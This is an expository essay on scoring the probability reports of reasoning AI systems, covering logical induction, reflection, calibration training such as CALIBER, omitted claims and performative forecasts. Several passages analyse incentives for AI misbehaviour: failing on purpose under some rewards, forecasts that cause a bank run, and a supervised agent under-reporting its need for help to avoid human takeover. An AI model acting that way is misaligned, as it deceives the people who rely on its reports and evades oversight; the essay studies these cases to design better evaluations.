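Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence in a formal language. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 42 cents represents a probability of 0.42. Meanwhile, a slow process proves and publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to set sensible prices before the proofs arrive.

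Traders then try to make money from the reasoner. A trader is a program that takes the price history as input and calculates how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell at the current prices. It must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains don't. The trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or disproved yet, so Garrabrant and colleagues value those shares under every combination of truth values consistent with the theorems published so far.

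Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and the proof appears on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $5 by then, which is the most it can lose. After that, every share it buys for 50 cents is certain to be worth $1, so its profit grows without limit.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it is a theorem that at least one of two sentences is true, and the reasoner prices them at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 and will be worth at least $10, whichever sentence is true.

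A market meets the logical induction criterion if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for any process that publishes theorems, there is a program whose prices meet this criterion.

The proof has to deal with sentences about the prices themselves, such as one that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. Below 50 cents, this sentence is worth $1, so a trader should buy it. At 50 cents or more it is worthless, so a trader should sell it. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, they could profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trade to vary continuously with the prices. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between.

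Several desirable properties follow from the criterion. Prices eventually settle, because if a price swung between 0.3 and 0.7 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The reasoner also learns patterns before it can prove them. If a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the reasoner comes to expect one of these outputs long before it could finish running the program. And if the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, it learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular distant digit being a 7.

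Calibration follows for a similar reason. If only half of the sentences priced at 70 cents turned out true, a trader could sell shares in them and make 20 cents a share on average. Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors, the reasoners that meet the criterion, are well calibrated, and also unbiased if they get good feedback about which sentences are true.

A logical inductor also comes to treat its later beliefs as more reliable than its present ones. Over time, the probability it assigns to a sentence gets closer to the probability it expects to assign on a chosen later day. This is an approximate martingale property for a reasoner whose beliefs change through calculation.

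### Why logical induction doesn't score a trace

All these results hold only in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues give no useful upper limit on how long a reasoner might take to learn a pattern, and they call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on.

A bigger obstacle to using the criterion as a score is that no finite stretch of bad prices violates it, because a trader can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days. We could replace a logical inductor's prices for the first million days with arbitrary numbers, and it would still be a logical inductor. Either A's three reports or B's could therefore be a logical inductor's first three prices for a sentence.

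A tester can still use the idea by looking for a simple trading rule that makes money from a system's reports over many questions. If A started at 0.50 and ended at 0.90 on every bill, a trader who bought at the first report and sold at the last would make 40 cents each time.

Excess movement also measures the profit of a particular trader. This trader buys p − 0.5 shares when the report is p (selling if that is negative) and closes the position at the next report. On the one bill we have, it buys nothing at 0.50, then buys a tenth of a share at 0.60 and sells it at 0.90 for a profit of 3 cents. The trader's profit is always half the excess movement with the sign reversed, and A's excess movement was −0.06. Measuring excess movement therefore tests the reports against one simple trader, whereas a logical inductor must not be exploitable by any polynomial-time trader.

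### Trusting one's later beliefs

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that anyone should show this kind of trust in her later self. According to his *reflection principle*, if she supposes that she will later give a claim the probability r, then on that supposition she should give it the probability r now:

P_now(claim | P_later(claim) = r) = r.

When we average over all the values r might take, her present belief equals her expected later belief.

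The standard counterexamples involve errors a person can foresee. Someone on her way to a party may expect that, after four drinks, she will be 95% sure she can drive home safely, but she shouldn't be 95% sure now. Someone who knows what she had for dinner tonight may also know that she will have forgotten it in a year. Her later uncertainty gives her no reason to be uncertain today.

A reasoner should defer to the belief it would reach after further thinking if that thinking loses no information and the reasoner has good reason to trust its method. Suppose a system is using trial division to judge whether 7,387 is prime. After trying 2, 3 and 5, it should defer to what it would report after trying every prime up to 79, because the later report would use the same information and more. The later report happens to be further from the truth, since 7,387 is 83 × 89, but the system couldn't have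 predicted that from the first three divisions.

Suppose a system is told to list reasons why a bill will pass, and such lists always raise its stated probability from 0.50 to 0.80. The system can predict this change, but it shouldn't move to 0.80 now, because the list would have raised its probability whether or not the bill was going to pass. It should discount the later report instead.

These two cases suggest a test that uses outcomes. Suppose that half of the bills to which A first gives 0.50 pass. By Bayes' rule, we should defer to A's later report of 0.90 on one of these bills if A reaches 0.90 nine times as often on those that pass as on those that fail. If A reaches 0.90 equally often on both, its thinking added no information, and its best report is still 0.50. If A reaches 0.90 three times as often on bills that pass, the thinking was useful, but the report should have been 0.75.

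A system might also forget. If its early reasoning has dropped out of the text it can see, a later report may rest on less information than an earlier one, as with the person who can't remember her dinner.

### Estimators that can't predict their own errors

A logical inductor assigns a probability to a claim based on which ways of assigning probabilities have done well so far. Mathematicians often instead estimate a quantity from an argument that falls short of a proof, as with the estimate of 0.11 for 7,387. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask what rules such estimates should obey.

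A *heuristic estimator* is a hypothetical program G that takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y | Π). It takes account of the arguments it receives and doesn't look for others. In the main example, Y is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101, 102 and so on up to 120. Without any arguments, G should treat each digit as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which averages 4.5, and estimate 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A proof that the second is 4 brings it back to 90, and after all twenty proofs it reaches the true value of 78.

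Christiano and colleagues' guiding idea is that a heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. One version is

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′),

where Π′ is a smaller set of arguments contained in Π. If G has seen only the arguments in Π′, its guess about what it would estimate after seeing the rest should equal its current estimate. This is the martingale property again, with arguments in place of evidence.

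A weakness of this rule is that a program could satisfy it by returning its current estimate whenever someone asks for its later one. A language model could do the same if a tester asked it to predict its own final report. It could repeat its current number every time, yet its reports could still drift upwards on every question.

Christiano and colleagues therefore try a second version that can be checked from outside. They choose a distribution of questions and some feature X of each question, and require the error to be uncorrelated with it:

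average of (Y − estimate) × X = 0.

If X is always 1, the rule requires only that the errors average zero, so a system that reports 0.11 for every number near 7,387 passes. The same system fails if X is 1 for numbers that end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 and 0 for the rest. Four numbers in ten have these endings, and about 28% of those are prime, so the average of X times the error is 0.4 × (0.28 − 0.11) = 0.07. Christiano and colleagues prove that an estimator passes for X exactly when adding a multiple of X to its estimates couldn't reduce its average squared error. For yes/no questions, that error is the Brier score, so a system that fails could have improved its score by using X.

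But they doubt that this is the right way to define a good heuristic estimator. They tried it on two hard problems. One was to estimate the average product of a set of related random quantities. They showed that calculating the estimate with a linear formula, the simplest kind, is at least as hard as counting the solutions to certain puzzles, which nobody knows how to do quickly.

The other problem was to estimate the permanent of a matrix, which is like its determinant but without the minus signs. One estimator passed the test for three chosen features, but it sometimes gave negative estimates for matrices with only positive entries, whose permanents must be positive. A more natural estimator avoided the negative estimates but failed the test.

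These difficulties matter less to someone who only wants to evaluate an existing system, because she can check its errors on a sample of questions with known answers without constructing the ideal estimator. But the negative permanents show that a system's errors can average to zero even when some of its answers are plainly wrong.

### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane suggested in 2012 that beliefs about mathematics could be more or less incoherent. They start from a betting game devised by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, in which a bookie sets a price for each bet and a gambler chooses which bets to buy or sell. The bookie is incoherent if the gambler can guarantee a profit.

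In this game, any uncertainty about mathematics is incoherent. The sixth decimal digit of π is 2 in every possible state of the world, so a bookie who values it at 4.5 is sure to lose to a gambler who knows the digit. Seidenfeld and colleagues point out that rounding a set of probabilities to two or even ten decimal places can also make them incoherent, though rounding to ten is a less serious fault. They propose measuring incoherence by the sure loss relative to the size of the bets.

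For a single mathematical quantity, one version of this measure is the absolute difference between the price and the true value. The incoherence of the reports on 7,387 then starts at 0.11, rises to 0.42 after the first check and 0.99 just before the end, and falls to zero once the system finds the factor.

This measure rewards exaggeration, as any absolute difference does, so it can't serve as a scoring rule. The Brier score still encourages honest reports about mathematical claims, because the proof that it is proper doesn't depend on where the uncertainty comes from.

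The more useful part of the proposal covers how a bookie should reason when some of her prices are already incoherent. Suppose she assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to three exclusive possibilities, one of which must be true. These add up to 0.9 instead of 1. She then has to price a bet on the third against the first that is called off if the second occurs. Bayes' rule gives 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.67, and Seidenfeld and colleagues show that this price won't increase her rate of loss, so a reasoner can sensibly use Bayes' rule without first repairing all its beliefs.

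They also show that the results of a computation can serve as data. In their example, someone picks random points in a circle that contains a square whose corners touch the edge. The share of points that lands in the square approaches 2/π, and 10¹⁶ points are enough to make her more than 99.9% sure that the sixth decimal of π is 2. If her starting belief doesn't rule out any value, her estimate approaches the right one and her incoherence shrinks to zero, even if she started out incoherent.

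In this example, learning about π resembles learning from an experiment because the points are random. Trial division has no such randomness, so we needed a class of numbers to interpret 0.11 and 0.42.

### Choosing the questions and the computation

To apply this kind of standard, an evaluator has to name a *reference class*, the set of questions she will average over. The number 7,387 belongs to many classes, and each gives a different probability of being prime. Among whole numbers of about its size, the probability is 0.11. Within that range, it is 0.22 for odd numbers, 0.28 for numbers that end in 7, and 0.42 for numbers that end in 7 and aren't multiples of 3. If the class contains only 7,387, the probability is zero, because 7,387 isn't prime.

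The narrowest class always gives 0 or 1, which is the impossible standard we started with. To avoid that standard, the evaluator also has to limit how much computation the system may use, and divide the questions only by features the system could have detected within that limit. A system that has had time to read the last digit should report 0.28 rather than 0.11, but it can't know about the factors 83 and 89 until it has had time to look for factors that large.

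Once she has fixed both, she can separate excusable ignorance from error. The table above gives an average Brier score of 0.065 for a system that has tried dividing by only 2, 3 and 5. If a system does the same work but reports 0.60 for the numbers that pass, its average is about 0.074. The extra 0.009 is error, and the other 0.065 is due to the limit on its computation. Whether it should have done more divisions is a separate question, which depends on how much computation they would have taken.

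The evaluator's choice of questions can change the verdict on the same system. Suppose she makes the test challenging by using equal numbers of primes and products of two large primes. Every number in the set passes the check for divisibility by 2, 3 and 5, so a system that relies on the density of primes will always raise its reported probability that a number is prime from 0.11 to 0.42. An observer could predict the increase, and both reports are too low, since half the numbers are prime. But the same reports would have been correct for numbers picked at random. The evaluator should tell the system how she chose the questions, because otherwise her score partly depends on how well it guesses her method.

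This standard is harder to apply to questions like the bill, because nobody knows the best probability a system could reach in a thousand words of reasoning. An evaluator can partly apply it by giving a system many similar bills with the same budget for each, then grouping its reports by features it could easily have noticed, such as whether the bill's sponsor belongs to the majority party. If reports of 0.60 come true 80% of the time for majority bills and 40% of the time for the others, the system has missed something it could have noticed. If she finds no such pattern, there may still be one she didn't check for.

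She can do all this without deciding whether a language model can be rational, because predictable errors in a model's reports hurt someone who relies on them either way. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish a person with contradictory beliefs, who breaks the rules of rationality, from a toaster, to which those rules don't apply. They argue that the rules apply to some language models but not others, depending partly on whether training has rewarded the model for being truthful.

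For A, the evaluator might specify that all the bills were introduced in the same session, that A has no access to news, and that A reports its belief after 0, 500 and 1,000 words of reasoning. A's first report, 0.50, would then be reasonable if about half of the bills that A can't tell apart before it writes any reasoning become law. Its report of 0.90 would be reasonable if nine in ten of the bills that look equally promising to it after 1,000 words become law.

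## When the answer or the claims are not yet chosen

A's three reports on the bill all concern one proposition, so 0.50 can be compared with 0.90. Such a comparison isn't meaningful if a system changes its answer while it reasons.

Suppose a system has to pick the capital of Australia from three cities. Halfway through its reasoning it reports "Sydney, 60%", and at the end it reports "Canberra, 70%". The reported confidence rises by ten points, but the probabilities it gives each city may have changed much more.

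| City | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Canberra | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Melbourne | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The system moved 40 points from one city to another. The headline figures hide this because 60% and 70% are probabilities of different propositions.

Scoring all the options removes the confusion. Brier's original version does this by adding up the squared gaps for every option. Canberra is the right answer, so the halfway report scores 0.6² + 0.7² + 0.1² = 0.86 and the final one scores 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.14. If the capital had been Sydney, the score would have worsened from 0.26 to 1.14. Scoring only the headline also ignores how the system spread the rest of its belief. A system that says "Sydney, 60%" would score 0.36 whether it gave Canberra 0.39 or 0.01.

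Headline figures also distort the predictability tests. Suppose an ideal Bayesian thinks two answers are equally likely, then gets a clue that is right three times in four. Its confidence in its favourite answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75 whichever way the clue points. An observer can predict this rise even though the reasoner has made no mistake. The tester should therefore track each option separately. For the Australian question, the headline figures give an excess movement of −0.02, which looks like slightly too little movement. Summing over the three cities gives 0.24, because the beliefs moved a lot while uncertainty hardly fell.

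Open-ended questions don't come with a list of options. A tester can build one from the answers a system gives over many attempts and add an "anything else" option, but must then decide which answers mean the same thing.

### Forecasting success before there is an answer

Many systems report only how likely they are to be right, which could refer to their current answer or their eventual one. The Bayesian with two equally likely answers has a 0.50 chance of being right if it must answer at once, and a 0.75 chance if it can wait for the clue. If it reports honestly, its trace of the first probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75, while its trace of the second is at 0.75 from the start. Yoon and colleagues measured the first probability when they stopped a model and made it answer. The own-answer target is the probability that the eventual answer will be right.

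The wording of the request matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the prompt before reasoning asks the model how likely it is to solve the problem and tells it not to try yet. A later prompt shows the model its own answer and asks how likely that answer is to be correct.

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, collected both kinds of report from seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The later reports were usually better, mostly by modest margins. The largest improvement was in mathematics, where the two commercial models' average calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.21 and their AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. The higher calibration error counts against the first reports, because a forecast made before an attempt can still be well calibrated. Their lower AUROC doesn't show that they were bad, because such a forecast can't reflect how the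 attempt went.

Finlay and colleagues built their training method, CALIBER, around the difference between the two reports. The model writes one probability before it reasons and another after it answers. During training, it attempts each problem 32 times. The penalty for the first report is its squared difference from the share of those attempts that succeeded, and the penalty for the second is its squared difference from 1 if that particular answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. A right answer also earns a reward of 1.

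One of their examples is a puzzle in which one person has flu, and after two rounds of infection 196 people have it. The task is to find how many people each infected person infects per round. The model first reported a confidence of 0.80. It then set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 where the puzzle required a whole number, guessed 14 instead of the correct 13, and reported 0.30. If the model solves this puzzle on four attempts in five, 0.80 was a good report before it had chosen an answer, and 0.30 was a good report after it had guessed 14.

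Finlay and colleagues trained two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained other copies to give a single report, either before or after reasoning. The table shows calibration errors, with the best single-report method in each row.

| Model and test | Right/wrong reward only | Best single-report method | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|
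| 7B, mathematics | 0.211 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.121 | 0.082 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.162 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.374 | 0.399 |

Mathematics accuracy was lower with CALIBER than with the ordinary reward, by 0.9 points for the smaller model and 1.6 points for the larger one. The method that scored 0.023 in the third row gave nearly the same number every time and had an AUROC of 0.51, so CALIBER's tiny lead there understates its advantage.

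All the CALIBER figures in the table are for the second report. The larger model's first reports were poor. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, it answered about 5% correctly, but its first reports averaged 0.88 both on the questions it went on to get right and on those it got wrong. In mathematics, they averaged 0.94 when it went on to answer correctly and 0.91 when it didn't. The smaller model did better in mathematics, with averages of 0.79 and 0.63.

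The training algorithm may be partly responsible. It works by comparing attempts at the same problem, and all 32 attempts share one target for the first report, so there is little to compare. Finlay and colleagues dealt with this by training the first report alone for 400 steps in the smaller model and 100 in the larger one.

Swapping the two targets raised the final report's calibration error for both models on all three datasets outside mathematics. For the larger model on TriviaQA, the error more than doubled, to 0.256. In mathematics, the smaller model did slightly better with the swap.

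The swap probably causes harm through the final report. For the first report, the true success rate is the best answer whether the trainer uses one result or the average of many, though using one result adds noise. But a final report trained towards the shared success rate should stay close to that rate even when the attempt has clearly gone wrong. On the flu puzzle, the model would learn to keep reporting 0.80.

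### Fixing how the system will continue

The chance of eventual success depends on how the system reasons from there. It might solve a problem half the time with 200 words of working, three quarters of the time with 2,000, and nearly always with a calculator. The first report therefore has a definite target only if the tester states the word limit, the tools and how the model picks its words. Researchers call a rule for how a system behaves a *policy*. Raghu and colleagues define the right report at each checkpoint as the probability of eventual success under a fixed policy, given everything that has happened so far.

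As with a stopped run, a tester can estimate this probability by rerunning the system from the same point. If the true probability is 0.75, the estimate is typically off by 0.15 with eight runs and by 0.08 with 32. Thirty-two runs are usually enough to show that a first report of 0.95 is wrong, but not enough to show that a first report of 0.80 is wrong.

Under a fixed policy, an ideal reasoner's probability of eventual success obeys the martingale property, so the predictability tests apply to it. Kale used the same relationship to improve early forecasts. He trained a simple predictor to judge whether a model's answer was right, using the model's internal state after it had answered. He then trained a second predictor to match that judgement using only the internal state before the answer. Because the second predictor minimises the squared difference between its estimate and the later one,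 its best output is the average of the later estimates, which is also what the martingale property requires of a first belief. The second predictor recovered much of the benefit of waiting for the answer, without the model having to write one.

A system could also fail on purpose and honestly report zero. Damani and colleagues' reward of 1 for a right answer removes that incentive when there is one report, but it may be too small when there are two. Suppose the trainer scores both against the result of the single attempt, and the reasoning reveals nothing about how the attempt is going. An honest system with a chance q of success then earns, on average,

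q − 2q(1 − q) = q(2q − 1).

This is negative when q is below one half, so on hard problems the system would score higher by failing on purpose. CALIBER mostly avoids this problem, because the average of 32 attempts has so little noise that an honest first report barely lowers the score. A trainer who scores every report against the single result can avoid it by keeping the sum of the reports' weights at or below 1.

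Guo and colleagues trained an uncertainty marker whose target is less clear. They say it doesn't estimate whether the final answer will be right, but the reward depends on whether that answer is right, so a model that flags a bad step and then recovers earns less than one that never flagged it.

### Choosing which claims to make

A system that writes a biography or a briefing also chooses which claims to include. Suppose it could make ten claims, with well-calibrated beliefs of 0.95 in five of them and 0.60 in the other five. If it states all ten with honest probabilities, its expected Brier score is 0.144. If it leaves out the weaker five, the score improves to 0.048, but the reader loses five claims, about three of which were true.

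Leaving out claims can also make a system look as if it had grown more confident when none of its beliefs have changed. A draft with all ten claims has an average confidence of 0.775, and a final version with only the five highest-confidence claims has an average of 0.95.

A system can also cover the same topics but make vaguer claims about them. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a model they had taught to express uncertainty wrote more accurate biographies than one trained specifically for accuracy. They think this was because more of its claims were imprecise but correct.

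To measure omissions, a tester needs a full list of the facts that matter. Santillana's *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) used timing data from Formula 1 races, from which a program can derive every relevant fact about a decision such as when to change tyres. Six models explained such decisions in three languages. In Portuguese, Grok 4.3 had the highest share of correct claims, 89%, but stated only 46% of the relevant facts. On a measure that combines the two, it came last and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first.

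Grok omitted fewer facts in English than in Portuguese. It covered 84% of the facts in English and came first on the combined measure, though a content filter had removed some of its cases. Prompting models to include more facts didn't reliably help. When Santillana told five of the models to state every fact they could support, average coverage in English fell from 60% to 47%. Santillana didn't ask the models for probabilities, so the study shows what happens when a tester counts only the claims a system makes. It doesn't show that training on a Brier score causes omissions.

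#### Questions fixed by the evaluator

One remedy is for the evaluator to choose the questions before the system writes, then score every one. If the text doesn't address a question, she scores the probability a reader would have given without reading the text. The table applies this method to the ten claims.

| What the evaluator scores | All ten claims stated | Surest five stated |
|---|---|---|
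| Only the claims in the text | 0.144 | 0.048 |
| All ten, with silence counted as 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.149 |
| All ten, with silence counted as 0.2 | 0.144 | 0.224 |

Leaving out the weaker claims now worsens the score. The effect is small for a reader who would have said 0.5 anyway, since hearing 0.60 hardly helps her, but much larger for a reader who would have said 0.2.

*ElicitationGPT* (2024) describes a way to automate this. A language model turns a text into a set of reports on fixed points, and a proper scoring rule scores them. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) adds the treatment of silence used in the table. It allows a text only to assert a point, deny it or leave it out, so it cannot represent a claim believed at 0.60. Under the Brier score, with silence counted as 0.5, a system should assert a point only if it is more than 75% sure.

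Fixed questions turn the system's claims into fixed events, which every scoring method can handle. But the evaluator has to know in advance what matters to the reader, and she should keep the questions private, or the system can write to answer them and neglect everything else.

#### Credit for coverage

Another remedy is to reward a system for how much it covers. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives more credit for each supported claim up to a chosen number, K, which represents how many facts a user cares about. The cap is useful because people usually can't list everything an ideal answer would contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead builds a list of facts from documents retrieved for the query.

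These measures count claims as right or wrong and ignore stated probabilities. A trainer could combine them with the Brier score by paying a bonus b for each true claim and subtracting that claim's Brier score. A claim with a probability p of being true then adds

bp − p(1 − p) = p(p + b − 1)

to the expected total, so it is worth including whenever p is above 1 − b. With a bonus of 0.3, the system would still leave out the claims it believes at 0.60. With a bonus of 0.5, it would include them. Honest reporting stays best, because the bonus doesn't depend on the stated probability. However, the system could collect the bonus for any number of obvious truths, so the trainer still needs a cap or a list.

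#### The reader's forecasts

Band and colleagues judge a text by how well people can forecast after reading it. Suppose a doctor reads a model's clinical note and then has to decide what the patient has. The model is *linguistically calibrated* for her if the forecasts she makes from its notes are calibrated.

To train for this, Band and colleagues turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the subject. A reader used the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers, and the model's reward was the log of the probability given to the right one. Using people to read every paragraph would have been too slow, so the researchers trained two models to do it instead. One extracted every candidate answer from the paragraph, and the other gave each a probability. Answers missing from the paragraph got zero, so the model risked a very large penalty if it left out an answer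 it thought might be right.

Before this training could start, Band and colleagues had to teach the model to express doubt. They had it write many paragraphs on each subject, then used a second model to merge them into one. The merged paragraph stated claims with high confidence if they appeared in most of the original paragraphs and low confidence if they were rare. They then trained the first model to write paragraphs like the merged ones.

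They did this with Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. Readers of its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of a version trained for accuracy, and were right at least as often. This was true of both human and simulated readers, and simulated readers showed the same improvement on science questions. The calibration was about as good as with GPT-4, which got far more facts right.

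Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore anything they already knew, so the results apply to people who rely entirely on the text. Each question was also about the main subject of its paragraph, so the model had little reason to cover side issues. A text that is calibrated for one reader may also mislead another, for example if doctors take "fairly sure" to mean 70% and patients take it to mean 95%.

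*LoVeC* (2025) also trains models to state numerical confidence within long texts, using reinforcement learning, and reports that the texts stayed as long and as accurate as before. Comparing their length before and after training helps detect omitted claims, although a text can stay the same length while its claims become vaguer.

### Reports that change the outcome

A report can also influence the event it forecasts. If a newspaper printed A's forecast of 0.90 for the bill, undecided legislators might vote for it to be on the winning side. Proofs that a scoring rule is proper usually assume that reports have no such influence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

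If a forecaster reports probability r for an event whose true probability is p, her expected Brier score is (r − p)² + p(1 − p). She can't change the second term unless her report influences the event. If p depends on r, she can lower that term by choosing a report that makes the outcome more certain.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts a run on a bank. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, a forecast of r leads to a run with probability

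r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are accurate once people have reacted to them. Oesterheld and colleagues call these *fixed points* and use them as their standard of honesty. A forecast of 0.1 has an expected Brier score of 0.09. But a forecast of 1 leads to a run with probability 0.946 and has an expected score of 0.054, the best available. So the Brier score rewards the AI for an inaccurate forecast that makes a bank run very likely, even though an accurate forecast of 0.1 would probably have left the bank safe.

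The same problem occurs beyond the Brier score and bank runs. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where exactly one forecast is accurate but a different one scores better. If the way people react to forecasts is drawn at random, then under fairly mild conditions the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly accurate unless it is at the edge of the range, such as a probability of 0 or 1. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes each, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the resulting probabilities.

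When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a different proper scoring rule can keep the best report as close to the truth as the designer likes. However, such a rule might penalize an error near a probability of two thirds thousands of times more than the same error near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee errors that small.

The same problem arises for agents that people supervise. Suppose an agent has a 0.2 chance of finishing a task alone, and a human with a 95% success rate takes over whenever the agent reports less than 0.3. If the agent honestly reports 0.2, the human takes over, the task probably succeeds, and the agent's expected Brier score is 0.61. If it reports 0.3, nobody intervenes, the task probably fails, and its expected score is 0.17. The agent therefore gets a better score by hiding that it needs help. No report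 would be accurate, since any report below 0.3 leads to a success rate of 0.95 and any report of 0.3 or above leads to 0.2.

A company can solve this by changing the target to success without help. To score it, the company picks some runs at random, lets the agent finish them alone regardless of what it reports, and scores only those. The agent's report then has no effect on the scored outcomes. The drawback is that some customers have to wait while an agent fails.

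Another remedy keeps the target and changes how the system learns. The trainer publishes a forecast, observes how often the event follows, and trains the next forecast to match that frequency, without giving the system credit for its influence on the event. Repeating this can produce an accurate forecast, but the result may still be bad. In the bank example, forecasts that start at 0.5 settle at 0.1, and forecasts that start at 0.7 settle at 0.9. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proposes a simple class of scoring rules for yes/no events that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

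A system's reports may also affect its later reasoning. A CALIBER model's first number stays in the text it reads as it works, and an early report of 0.20 might make it give up sooner. To check for this, a tester can substitute a different number and see whether accuracy changes. She can also collect early reports from a copy of the run and delete them before the system continues.

### What the five views can handle

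The five views differ in how much the evaluator must add before they work in each case.

| View | The answer changes | The system forecasts its own success | The report affects the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final report | Works | Works with a reward for right answers | Can reward manipulation |
| Improvement | Needs a score over all options | Needs an outside baseline | Can reward manipulation |
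| Every report | Needs a score over all options | Needs a fixed policy and a reward for right answers | Can reward manipulation |
| Predictable changes | Needs a separate test for each option | Needs a fixed policy | Can miss manipulation |
| Limited computation | Needs a fixed set of options | Needs a fixed policy | Can miss manipulation |

The table leaves out claims that the AI system chooses itself because none of the five views is enough on its own to score them. All five apply once the evaluator either fixes the questions or uses a reader's forecasts.

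Scoring a system on how much its forecasts improve is particularly awkward when it forecasts its own success. Suppose it honestly reports a 0.75 chance of success, the attempt goes badly, it honestly lowers its report to 0.20, and its answer is wrong. Its Brier score improves from 0.56 to 0.04. On another attempt, it goes from 0.75 to 0.95 and is right, and its score improves only from 0.06 to 0.003. The system gets far more credit for noticing a failure than for succeeding, although its first report was equally good both times.

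The last two views don't directly reward manipulation, but they don't reliably detect it either. A forecaster that always announces a 0.9 chance of a bank run, and never revises it, has a Martingale Score and an excess movement of zero. If runs then follow nine times in ten, comparing its forecasts with the outcomes would also reveal no problem. To discover that the forecasts were causing the runs, the evaluator would have to withhold some forecasts and see whether the banks survived.

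## Whether longer reasoning improves the reports or only raises confidence

When a system thinks for longer, its stated confidence can rise whether it finds mistakes in its answer or just collects reasons for the answer it already has.

A system's calibration can improve without any change in its reports of how likely its answers are to be right. Suppose it reports 0.90 on every question. With a short *reasoning budget* (the limit on how much it may write before answering), it gets 60% right. With a longer budget, it gets 80% right. Its overconfidence falls from 30 points to 10, and its Brier score improves from 0.33 to 0.17. But its reports are all still 0.90, so they are no better for deciding which answers to check. We therefore need separate measures of accuracy, average confidence, and how well the reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

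### A model that never changes its first guess

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that reasoning beyond a certain length can make language models overconfident. They derive this from a "commitment model". In this model, the system picks a first guess and never changes it. It then writes reasoning in which each new word is at least as likely as the last to support that guess. The more of the reasoning supports the guess, the higher the confidence the system states.

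Suppose a system's first guess is right 60% of the time. Its stated confidence is 0.70 after short reasoning and 0.90 after long reasoning, but it is still right 60% of the time. The longer reasoning therefore worsens its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.33.

This result follows from the assumptions, since a system that can't change its guess can't become more accurate by thinking. The assumption about confidence matters just as much, because a system that knew its reasoning would support any first guess could ignore that support and keep reporting 0.60. The proof shows what would happen if models behaved this way, but we need data to tell whether they do.

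Hiremath and Hiremath tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 47 trick questions. One asks how many days a frog needs to climb a 10-metre wall if it climbs 3 metres each day and slips back 2 each night. The answer is 8, because on the eighth day the frog reaches the top before it can slip. They varied reasoning length by changing the instructions, which ranged from "answer directly" to exploring several approaches and checking the work. They ran every question three times under each instruction and asked the model for its confidence, from 0 to 1, after each answer. The average confidence in the table is the sum of the accuracy and the overconfidence they report.

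| Reasoning | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 95.4% | 49.3 points |
| Two or three sentences | 73.2% | 98.1% | 24.9 points |
| Step by step | 65.3% | 98.9% | 33.6 points |
| Several approaches, with checks | 73.9% | 98.4% | 24.5 points |

The model was almost certain of its answers from the start, so its confidence had little room to rise. Accuracy rose by 28 points between the shortest and longest reasoning, and overconfidence halved. This is the opposite of what the paper's title suggests, and it contradicts the commitment model, in which accuracy can't change. Overconfidence did grow between the second and third rows, where accuracy fell by 8 points, but each row has only about 40 to 50 usable responses, so that fall could easily be due to chance.

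The paper's main argument instead uses expected calibration error, which it reports as 0.044, 0.104, 0.050 and 0.015 for the four rows. These figures can't be right if they come from the same responses as the table, because an average of the gaps between confidence and accuracy in separate bins can't be smaller than the overall gap. With no reasoning, the error would have to be at least 0.493. Even if we accept the figures, the error was lowest with the most reasoning, whereas the theory predicts that it falls at first and then rises.

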